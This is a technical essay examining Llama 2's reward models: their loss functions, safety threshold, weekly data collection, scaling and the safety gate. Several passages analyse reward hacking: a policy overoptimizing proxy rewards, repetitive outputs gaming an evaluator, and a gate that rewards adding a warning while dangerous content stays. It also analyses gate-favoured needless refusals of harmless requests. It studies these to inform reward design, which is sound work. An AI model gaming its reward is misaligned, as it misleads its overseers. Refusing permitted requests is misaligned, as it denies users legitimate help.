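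Nvidia then used the scaled loss for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), based on the earlier comparison. A wider test has since made the advantage of scaling look less certain. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of the two Nvidia datasets. The scaled loss had the higher average on RewardBench in five of the six combinations. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the margin loss had the higher total in four of the six. The main comparison didn't include the standard loss, which ignores preference strength, so it can't show whether either method was better than that.

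Afsharrad and colleagues also object that the margin loss, unlike the standard loss, isn't derived from a model of how people choose. If its sigmoid is read as a probability, then with a reward gap of 1 and a margin of 2, an annotator would have a σ(−1), or 27%, chance of preferring the first answer and a σ(−3), or 5%, chance of preferring the second. These probabilities add up to 32% instead of 100%.

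Their alternative, ordinal regression, divides the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the cut points along with the scores. The best version equalled or beat the margin loss in all six RewardBench comparisons and beat it in four of six on RM-Bench. They also tested how well score gaps predicted the annotators' grades on 448 held-out pairs, fitting cut points afterwards for the models that had not learned any. The margin model's predictions were within one grade of the annotators' 48.7% of the time, the scaled model's 37.1% and the ordinal model's 72.5%. Meta had introduced the margin so that bigger differences in quality would get bigger differences in score, and by this measure it worked better than scaling but much less well than the ordinal loss, which was designed for the purpose.

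*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10. Despite the name, this scales the loss rather than applying a margin, so the paper's results are not evidence about Meta's version.

### The extra loss for safety

The safety model had a different problem, because a pairwise loss can be low even when the scores don't separate safe answers from unsafe ones. For example, if two unsafe answers score 3 and 1 and the annotator preferred the first, the ranking is correct and the loss is only 0.127. But the sigmoid turns the scores into 0.95 and 0.73, so a rule that treated anything above 0.5 as safe would misclassify both.

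Meta therefore added an auxiliary loss that used the safe and unsafe labels. The Llama 2 paper names this term and reports its effect, but doesn't give its formula or its weight relative to the main loss. A natural choice would be to add −log σ(r) for each safe answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for each unsafe one. In the example, that would add 3.05 for the first answer and 1.31 for the second, and push both scores towards negative values. This form is a guess, but any term that rewards correct labels has to tie the scores to some fixed reference point, which the pairwise loss doesn't do.

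| Measure on the Meta Safety test set | Without the extra loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, only the chosen answer safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both answers safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both answers unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Average accuracy | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Recall of unsafe answers at a threshold of 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but recall, the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5, rose by 17.4 points, so the model missed about 10 of every 100 unsafe answers instead of 27. This is by far the largest effect in any reward-model ablation Meta has published.

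Recall alone doesn't show how well the model separated unsafe answers from safe ones, because a model that scored every answer below 0.5 would have a recall of 100%. Meta published no precision (the share of flagged answers that really were unsafe) at this threshold, with or without the extra loss. Part of the gain in recall could have come from the model scoring all answers lower. Accuracy on mixed pairs rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.3%, which suggests that the model did get somewhat better at telling safe and unsafe answers apart.

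### How accuracy varied

The finished models' average accuracies conceal a wide spread. Each model's accuracy on its own test set depended heavily on how strong the annotator's preference was:

| Annotator's grade | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
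| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| Average | 64.5% | 63.2% |

If the four grades had been equally common, the averages would have been 72.9% and 66.0%. The reported figures are lower, so the test sets must be weighted towards weaker preferences. An accuracy of around 55% on the weakest grade is not a serious flaw, because the annotators had said that they were unsure or saw almost no difference. Touvron and colleagues noted that human agreement was also higher on clearer pairs but gave no figures, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the reward models and how much from the labels.

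Meta's emphasis on pairs where one answer is clearly better makes sense for steering a policy away from bad answers. But fine distinctions also matter, because rejection sampling picks the best of several answers from the same policy, which will often be similar.

For the safety model, the safety labels are more informative than the grades. The model was at least 34 points more accurate on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer than on pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers. Weighting the accuracy on each of these three kinds of pair by its share of the full dataset gives 64.7%, close to the reported average, so the test set probably had a similar mix of pairs to the training data.

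The safety model was therefore good at detecting unsafe answers but weak at other comparisons. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. One safe answer flatly refuses, and another explains the risk and where to get help. Meta's guidelines favour the second. If this pair is typical of pairs with two safe answers, the model has only about a 57% chance of agreeing with the annotator, against 50% for a coin toss. A policy trained on the safety score would get a clear signal to avoid unsafe answers, but only a faint one about which safe answers are better.

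For comparison, Meta had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair. Its choices matched the annotators' on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. Open Assistant's public reward model matched them on 53.8% and 53.4%. Meta's reward models were more accurate than both, beating GPT-4 by 4.6 points on helpfulness and 6.4 points on safety.

The comparison favoured Meta's models, which had trained on choices from the same annotation programme as the test pairs, made under the same guidelines. GPT-4 got only a one-line instruction to choose between A and B. Meta's lead is therefore less surprising than how close GPT-4 came with no training for this task. The result applies to the 2023 version of GPT-4 with a very plain prompt, and it shows how hard these pairs were to decide using general judgement alone.

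### Could a single score be trusted?

Ranking accuracy measures how well a reward model compares two answers to the same prompt, but Meta also wanted to score individual answers, for instance to track whether a new policy was better than the last. To check whether these scores matched human judgments, it collected answers to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts, had three annotators rate each answer's quality on a seven-point scale, and plotted the average reward against the rating. Touvron and colleagues concluded that the reward models were well calibrated overall with human preferences and that the score could measure the quality of a single answer, even though the models were trained only on pairs.

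Meta uses "calibrated" loosely. In forecasting, it means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Meta checked whether average scores followed average ratings, which can hold even if individual scores are unreliable. Suppose answers rated 3 have an average score of 0.4 and answers rated 6 an average of 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random answer from the lower group will outscore one from the higher group about one time in five. Meta's plots included bands of one standard deviation, but the paper gives no correlation between scores and ratings.

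Wang and colleagues were more pessimistic about models trained on pairs of answers. Their best such model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and they advised comparing a score only with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. They recommended regression models, which learn to predict ratings on a set scale, for filtering by a fixed cutoff. Their advice applies more directly to Meta's helpfulness model than to its safety model, because the safety model was trained with an extra loss that gave its scores a reference point, which pairs alone can't supply.

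How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. If Meta compared two policies' average scores on the same prompts, any constant added to all of a prompt's scores would largely cancel out. It would not cancel out with a fixed cutoff such as 0.15. If all the answers to a prompt scored 1 point too high on the raw scale, some that should have fallen below the cutoff would score above it.

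## What did weekly data and larger reward models add?

Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained new reward models as the data accumulated. The accuracy it published is for the last of these models. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last held 249,356. Of the 1,418,091 comparisons in total, 45% came in the last three weeks.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Growth in total | Tokens per answer |
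|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | – | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 307% | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 133% | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 69% | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 55% | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 42% | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 43% | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 34% | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 34% | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 27% | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 21% | 251 |
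| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 23% | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 22% | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 21% | 259 |

These counts combine helpfulness and safety data. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to new annotators joining and existing ones getting faster with practice. The examples also got longer, partly because Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn dialogues. The average example (the dialogue so far plus one answer) grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. The last three batches contained 52% of all the tokens.

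### Why Meta kept collecting

A reward model learns from answers that existing policies wrote. Training a policy against it changes the answers that the policy writes. Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if its training data doesn't include answers like these. Before each new round of tuning, they therefore gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat. This kept the reward model on-distribution, meaning that its training data resembled the answers it had to score.

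Suppose an early policy answers medical questions briefly and only sometimes adds a warning to see a doctor. Annotators prefer the answers with the warning, so the reward model learns to score warnings highly. The policy then learns to add warnings everywhere, and some answers end up with five. No annotator has seen an answer like that, so the reward model may well give it the top score. A fresh batch of preference data would contain pairs in which annotators prefer an answer with one warning to an answer with five.

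Touvron and colleagues cite earlier work for the danger of using an old reward model on a newer policy's answers, but don't report testing it themselves. Anthropic's experiment with equal amounts of early and mixed data is better evidence. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert calls data from the current family of models "on-policy". He cites Malik and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025) for the finding that such data matters more for RLHF than popular datasets that pool answers from many models, but concedes that the need for it isn't well documented. Much of the support comes from developers who trained in several rounds and reported that doing so helped, and their accounts rarely separate the benefit of newer data from that of more data.

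### One week of the cycle

At the start of a cycle, annotators compared how Meta's current policy and an earlier one answered new prompts. Meta held out some of each batch of comparisons for testing and added the rest to its training data. It trained new reward models on the enlarged set and used the best available one to train candidate policies. It compared the candidates by their rewards, which was quick and inexpensive, and later had people evaluate the major versions. The new policy then supplied answers for the next round of annotation. Meta numbered only five RLHF versions in the 14 weeks, so not every batch had a newly numbered version to sample from.

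Meta paired answers from the old and new policies, so annotators' choices also showed, without extra annotation, how often the new policy beat the old one on prompts that neither had seen. If the new policy won 55% of 5,000 such pairs, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points and the improvement would be clear. Meta used this as a last check that a new version hadn't got worse, and the pairing also made the answers more varied. A small drawback is that half of the answers come from a policy that Meta is about to replace. Varying the sampling temperature also makes the comparison less reliable, since an answer may lose because of the sampling rather than the model. The Llama 2 paper gives no win rates from these comparisons.

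Weekly collection keeps a reward model on-distribution only if the training of new policies keeps pace, which is hard to manage. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early weeks go to calibration, and buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. They hope the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team whose new policy is late can't easily postpone the annotation and may have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

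### What the data cost, and what Meta kept

Meta disclosed no prices. Lambert made a rough estimate from market rates in *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM*, a post he published at the release. The post's summary puts the preference data at about $25 million, or just under $18 per comparison, while its main text gives figures of $20 million and $8 million. Lambert added a note that his estimate had been off by a factor of two because he had worked from prompts instead of comparisons, but the note doesn't include the corrected figure. Even the lowest of the three figures is 16 times the $500,000 he gives as an example of a smaller vendor contract.

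Meta released the chat models but not the reward models or the comparisons, so outside researchers can't repeat its accuracy measurements or retrain a reward model on the first seven batches to see what the other seven added. Lambert was annoyed at the time that nobody was releasing a strong reward model for others to examine. The lack of open preference data has lasted longer. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Nvidia's test of the margin loss used 6,766 pairs, about 0.5% of Meta's total.

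### Harder prompts and closer answers

The weekly batches differed in more than size, which makes any trend across them difficult to read.

Meta asked annotators to start with relatively simple prompts and gradually move to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Touvron and colleagues plotted the maximum and median reward of sampled answers to each batch's helpfulness prompts. Both declined over time, which they interpreted as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. The decline is consistent with that, but it is weaker evidence than the instructions to annotators, because reward models trained to compare answers to the same prompt don't necessarily give comparable scores across prompts.

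The answers within each pair also became more alike in quality. Annotators graded a growing share of pairs "negligibly better / unsure" and a shrinking share "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the policy improving, since it is harder to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one.

That drift can lower measured accuracy even if the reward model stays the same. The final helpfulness model would average 66.0% on a batch split equally among the four grades. It would average 61.7% on an invented batch with 10% "significantly better", 20% "better", 30% "slightly better" and 40% "negligibly better / unsure". A developer who tested each week's reward model only on that week's pairs could see accuracy fall while the model was improving.

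Meta's final test sets avoided this problem by pooling the held-out pairs from every batch. But each batch contributed the same number of test pairs, so the last three weeks, which supplied 45% of the comparisons, made up only about 21% of the test set. The published averages therefore give extra weight to the easier prompts and earlier policies of the first weeks, and may overstate how well the reward models judge the final policy's answers.

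### Accuracy had not levelled off

To study scaling, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of the weekly data. Larger models were more accurate when trained on a similar amount of data, and more data generally improved accuracy. Accuracy had not plateaued by the end of the 14 weeks, so Touvron and colleagues concluded that more annotation would improve it further.

The gains in the curves could come from more data or from newer data, because Meta added the batches in chronological order. If Meta tested every reward model on the pooled test set, the early models had to score answers from policies that didn't exist when their training data was collected. Some of the later gain would then come from training on the newer policies' answers. To isolate the effect of quantity, Meta could have trained on random samples of different sizes drawn from all 14 batches.

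The lack of a plateau is also less encouraging than it looks, because steady weekly improvement can require rapidly growing amounts of new data. From the tenth batch on, each week increased the running total of comparisons by 21% to 27%. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, each of those weeks would add a similar gain, and a week-by-week curve would look nearly straight. But that gain would have taken 136,729 new comparisons in the tenth week and 249,356 in the fourteenth.

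Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later measured such scaling more cleanly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, whose judgements they treated as the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Beyond that, proxies of every size improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster, which agrees with Meta's curves. Training on the same data four times didn't raise the gold score, but using four times as much data raised it substantially. That fits Meta's decision to train for a single pass and spend its money on new comparisons.

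The shape of the curve is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They consider a policy that picks answers after seeing M comparisons. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over a policy with no information about quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

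Here K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. The policy can do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected best of n draws from a bell curve rises only with the square root of log n.

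Their experiments matched the formula closely. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the strongly diminishing returns are more certain than the exact form of the curve.

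Applied to Meta's batch sizes, this curve gives a rough estimate of how much each stage added. By the end of the seventh batch, a fifth of the data would have produced 73% of the total gain made between the end of the first batch and the end of the fourteenth. The last three batches, with 45% of the data, would have added about 10%, and doubling the whole dataset would add another 11%. This calculation extrapolates well beyond 300,000 comparisons and applies the result to human labels, which Aouad and colleagues didn't test. It also doesn't account for the benefit of collecting answers from newer policies, because all their training answers came from one fixed policy. If a similar curve held for Llama 2-Chat, the late batches helped mainly by covering the newest policy's answers, and Meta might have got much of that benefit from smaller batches.

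Some newer judges level off early. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that uses written criteria generated by a separate model. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. According to the paper, this is because the written criteria make the task much simpler. Meta's reward models had to infer what annotators valued from their choices alone. The plateau therefore doesn't contradict Meta's curves, but it suggests that part of the 1.4 million comparisons served to teach the models what a developer can now state in words.

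The evidence on model size mostly supports Meta. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, then trained policies on the judges' choices between new pairs of the policy's own stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, rated the results on an Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into points. When the training judges gave only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating, averaged over its five best snapshots, was 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. Here, using a judge larger than the policy still helped. But among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, the 8B version did slightly better than the 14B one, at 1488 against 1437.

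### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Meta drew a stronger conclusion than its curves support. Touvron and colleagues called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the chat model's final performance. They wrote that, everything else being equal, a better reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement for Llama 2-Chat". The scaling experiment measured only the reward models, so to test this claim Meta would have had to train otherwise identical policies against reward models of different accuracy and have people compare the answers. Llama 2-Chat did improve as its reward models improved, but each new version also benefited from more prompts and a better policy to sample from.

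A more accurate reward model may not train a better policy, because accuracy counts every pair of answers equally, while training depends heavily on which answers score highest. If a prompt has ten answers, they make 45 pairs. A reward model that orders the best nine correctly but ranks the worst answer first gets 36 pairs right, or 80%. Another that ranks the best answer first and orders the rest at random gets 27 right on average, or 60%. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the top-scoring answer, so it would use the worst answer with the first model and the best with the second.

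Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose either of two answers, and a reward model scores the better one higher by δ. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the policy's logit for the better answer is δ/4. A gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.025, though the ranking is the same. Meta rescaled its rewards before PPO, which would remove a difference in scale shared by all prompts, but not one that varies between prompts.

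Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy pushes hard against an imperfect reward model. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, as the policy found answers that the proxy overrated. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward for picking the best of n answers followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning with PPO it followed

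$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α controls the early gain and β the later loss. For the first formula, the reward peaks at d = α/2β with a value of α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak value is 1.25. Halving β doubles it to 2.5 and lets the policy move twice as far, as measured by d, before the reward starts to fall. In the PPO runs, α did not change with the size of the reward model, so the advantage of larger reward models came from a smaller β. They were harder to exploit, which raised the peak.

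These results support a weaker version of Meta's claim. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would perform equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. But a better reward model helps only if training stops in time. Gao and colleagues also kept each reward model fixed during optimisation, whereas Meta replaced its reward models as the policy changed, which is the obvious way to postpone the decline.

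Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) posed a more direct challenge in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, finding that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models came from different stages of training, and their accuracies ranged from 49% to 69% on relevance, 64% to 77% on factuality and 44% to 70% on completeness.

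This result is suggestive at most, and doesn't show that a developer should aim for mediocre accuracy. Three other reward models scored the policies, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely above the best of the reward models under test. Such evaluators can't settle small differences between policies, and no human checked the outcome. All the experiments used one dataset with 3,853 training examples, and Chen and colleagues didn't vary the size of the reward model.

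By the following year, though, the doubt was common enough for *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) to start from it. Its introduction says that reward model benchmarks focus mostly on accuracy, and cites three empirical studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce stronger language models.

Raychev and colleagues found the same mismatch with much larger models. Their judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above zero. The mismatch also appeared within a single training run. A 4B reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the stronger policy.

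The ratings came from a learned judge that gave only verdicts, which may have favoured policies trained by judges of the same type. When another model compared the outputs on 80 prompts, it rated the verdict-only side better 42 times, too close to even to confirm the result. In one setting, 94% of the verdict-only policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. A human reader would soon tire of that, so the high ratings may partly reflect reward hacking against the evaluator. The experiment is good evidence that a more accurate judge isn't necessarily more useful in training, but it doesn't reliably show which judge people would prefer.

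Writing code allows a firmer test, because benchmarks can score the policy's programs without asking another reward model. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares five reward models by their accuracy on RM-Bench and by the average score of the policy that each one trained:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Trained policy's score on code |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 72.20 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 78.83 | 35.40 |
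| SkyworkRM-8B | 81.46 | 29.33 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 82.86 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 84.05 | 38.56 |

Within the CodeScaler family, the more accurate reward models also produced higher-scoring policies. That pattern doesn't hold for SkyworkRM-8B, which is more than nine points more accurate than AceCodeRM-7B but produced a policy that scored nearly four points lower. SkyworkRM-8B also beat CodeScaler-1.7B by three points at picking the best of eight programs, but produced a worse policy when used for reinforcement learning. A reward model can therefore suit rejection sampling better than PPO, or the reverse, and Meta used the same reward models for both.

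Most of this evidence is consistent if the condition "everything else being equal" is applied strictly. Accuracy is a reasonable guide when a developer enlarges a reward model or gives it more data and changes nothing else, as Meta did for its scaling curves. It is much less reliable for choosing between different kinds of reward model, but Meta also used it that way when it judged the margin term by a small gain in accuracy. That gain doesn't measure how the changed spread of scores would affect PPO. Training one policy with each version of the loss and comparing their answers would have been a better test.

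## How did the safety gate combine the two scores, and what did it reward?

PPO needs a single reward for each answer, but Meta's two reward models gave two scores. Touvron and colleagues didn't add or average them. They used a piecewise rule, a safety gate that selects one score and discards the other:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

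Here R_s and R_h are the answer's safety and helpfulness scores on the 0-to-1 scale. A prompt is tagged if Meta had marked it as one that might draw an unsafe answer. Two more steps turn the selected score into the final reward:

$$\tilde{R}_c = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c)\big)$$

$$R = \tilde{R}_c - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The gate uses the safety score if the prompt is tagged as risky or if the answer's safety score is below 0.15. The tag covers requests that Meta already knew were risky, while the threshold can also catch unsafe answers to untagged prompts. For example, a request for a bedtime story is harmless, but if the policy writes a story containing a racial slur, a safety score below 0.15 would still replace the helpfulness score.

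On a tagged prompt, the formula gives the helpfulness score no weight, however safe the answer is. This is stricter than the description by Touvron and colleagues, who wrote that they "prioritize the scores from the safety model" for such prompts.

### From the selected score to the reward

The logit converts the selected score back into the reward model's raw score. Meta set its threshold on the 0-to-1 scale but trained the policy on the raw scale. On the raw scale, raising a safety score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65, slightly more than raising it from 0.80 to 0.95. The policy was therefore still rewarded substantially for raising the safety score of an answer already rated safe.

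Whitening subtracts the mean from a set of rewards and divides by their standard deviation. Meta found this important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. Without it, the effect of β would depend on how widely the reward model spread its scores. The margin term, for example, pushes scores apart, and if a new reward model doubled the spread, the same β would restrain the policy half as much. After whitening, a reward of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Meta didn't specify which answers it whitened together, but the natural choice is each PPO batch of 512.

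Whitening also discards the overall level of the scores. If every answer in a batch is excellent, the average reward is still zero and the weaker answers get negative rewards. For example, four answers with safety scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 would get rewards of −1.21, −0.55, 0.29 and 1.47 if whitened on their own, though a person might see no difference in safety between them. A real batch would contain a wider range of scores, which would shrink these gaps.

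The last step subtracts the KL penalty. Meta set its coefficient, β, to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. A divergence of 20 would thus lower the reward by 0.2 standard deviations for the smaller models and 0.1 for the larger ones.

### Merging before whitening

Meta whitened the scores after the gate had merged them, so a batch could contain raw scores from both reward models. Nothing in the models' training required their scores to have the same average or spread.

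Suppose half of a batch consists of tagged prompts whose raw safety scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half has raw helpfulness scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The merged batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.87. After whitening, the safety scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.53, and the helpfulness scores average −0.53 with a standard deviation of 1.07.

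The difference in averages may do little harm, because PPO usually compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. The difference in spread is harder to remove. In this example, an answer that is one standard deviation more helpful than usual gains twice as much reward as one that is one standard deviation safer. DeepMind avoided this in Sparrow by rescaling each reward model's scores separately before adding them. Meta published neither the averages nor the spreads, so it is unknown which model had more influence, or by how much.

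### Four answers under the gate

In this example, the policy produces four answers to the same prompt. The answers are invented, but A and B have the scores Meta published for the Ponzi scheme explanation and the refusal to the dishonest car dealer, respectively. C is a careful answer that scores fairly well on both measures. D has the same helpfulness score as A and a slightly lower safety score.

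| Answer | R_s | R_h | Reward if tagged | Logit | Reward if untagged | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | −1.32 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.14 | −1.82 | 0.14 | −1.82 |

If the prompt is tagged, the order is B, C, A, D. B, the safe but unhelpful answer, ranks above C, the balanced one, because C's much higher helpfulness score doesn't count. If the prompt is untagged, the order is A, C, B, D. A ranks first despite a safety score of only 0.21, because any score of 0.15 or higher counts as safe enough.

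If these four answers made up the whole batch, whitening would turn the tagged rewards into −0.83 for A, 1.35 for B, 0.56 for C and −1.08 for D. The untagged ones would become 1.46, −0.83, 0.38 and −1.01. The logit and whitening always preserve the order of the rewards and change only the size of the gaps between them, which matters for PPO.

The balanced answer comes second either way, but averaging the two scores would put it first, at 0.80, ahead of A at 0.595, B at 0.575 and D at 0.56. The gate rewards safety on some prompts and helpfulness above a minimum level of safety on the rest, so it never rewards an answer for being good on both measures.

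### Scores from Meta's own examples

Meta also reported real pairs of scores from its experiment varying the amount of safety data. In one prompt, a user wants "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. In another, the user asks what the dessert "sex in a pan" tastes like. The third is the pizza invitation. Meta didn't report which of these prompts it had tagged, so the table gives the gate's output, before the logit and whitening, both with and without a tag.

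| Prompt | Answer | R_s (reward if tagged) | R_h | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast | Insulting jokes with a caution, from the variant with 1% of the safety data | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Roast | Insulting jokes with a caution, from the variant with 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Roast | Refusal followed by milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Roast | Refusal with advice but no jokes | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
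| Dessert | Description of an Asian stir-fry | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Dessert | Refusal to discuss an offensive topic | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Pizza | Cheerful acceptance | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pizza | Refusal and a comment on the word "abomination" | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The gate favours insults on the roast prompt unless the prompt is tagged, in which case it favours a refusal. With the tag, a refusal without jokes scores slightly higher than one that also offers milder material, though many people would consider the offer of milder material the better answer.

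The dessert and pizza prompts show the effect of a mistaken tag. With a tag on the dessert prompt, the refusal would beat the stir-fry answer by 2.21 on the raw scale. Without one, the stir-fry answer wins by 0.80, although its helpfulness score is low because it is wrong about the food. On the pizza prompt, the acceptance wins either way, but a tag would shrink its lead from 5.49 to 0.20. The untagged case also supports the gate's design, because a needless refusal gets a very low helpfulness score.

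Meta chose these prompts to illustrate how more safety data changed the model's behaviour, so they don't show how often the safety model scores a refusal above a good answer.

### The break at the threshold

Answers A and D could be almost identical, perhaps differing only in a sentence noting that the activity is illegal. Their safety scores differ by only 0.07, yet on an untagged prompt the reward is 0.14 for D and 0.98 for A, a difference of 5.7 on the raw scale. The raw reward for an answer this helpful jumps by 5.6 when its safety score rises from just under 0.15 to exactly 0.15.

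So the reward strongly encourages a policy that produces D to raise its safety score slightly, but not to raise it further once it has passed the 0.15 threshold. Adding a warning may be enough to pass, even if the dangerous content stays. The large jump in reward at the threshold also makes the reward noisy, because two wordings that a person would judge equally safe can fall on opposite sides of it and get very different rewards.

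For unhelpful answers, passing the safety threshold lowers the reward. Consider two answers to an untagged prompt. One has a safety score of 0.14, which falls below the threshold, so its reward is 0.14 regardless of its helpfulness. The other has a safety score of 0.16, which passes the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score of 0.05. On the raw scale, the rewards are −1.82 and −2.94. The second answer would get a higher reward if its safety score were just below the threshold.

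This reversal happens only when the answer that passes has a helpfulness score below 0.15. Both answers would then usually score well below the batch average, and PPO would make both less likely as long as the policy could also produce something better. The reversal is therefore probably a smaller problem than the missing incentive above the threshold. Both problems follow from the formula, but Touvron and colleagues didn't report seeing either in training.

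### What 0.89 precision and 0.55 recall mean

Meta chose a safety score threshold of 0.15 to filter out unsafe answers. On the Meta Safety test set, it reported a precision of 0.89, meaning that annotators had labelled 89% of the answers below the threshold as unsafe. Recall was 0.55, so the threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers.

A threshold of 0.5 would have caught far more unsafe answers, since the safety model's recall at that threshold was 90.4%. Meta didn't publish the precision at 0.5 or explain why it preferred 0.15. A lower threshold normally means fewer false alarms. This matters because a false alarm replaces a good answer's helpfulness score with a very low safety score. A harmless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.90 and a mistaken safety score of 0.10, for example, would lose 4.4 on the raw scale.

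The threshold misses 45% of unsafe answers, but tagging prompts adds a second protection. On a tagged prompt, the reward is always the safety score, so an unsafe answer that scores 0.21 gets a reward of 0.21. An unsafe answer is rewarded for helpfulness only if its prompt is untagged and the threshold misses it. If, say, 90% of unsafe answers came from tagged prompts and the threshold missed 45% of the rest, 4.5% of all unsafe answers would be rewarded for helpfulness. The real share could be higher, because requests subtle enough to escape tagging may also draw unsafe answers that the safety model finds hard to recognise.

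The Meta Safety test set consists of adversarial prompts, and similar prompts in the training data were presumably the most likely to be tagged. Meta therefore measured the threshold on the kind of prompt where it matters least, and published no figures for ordinary, untagged prompts.

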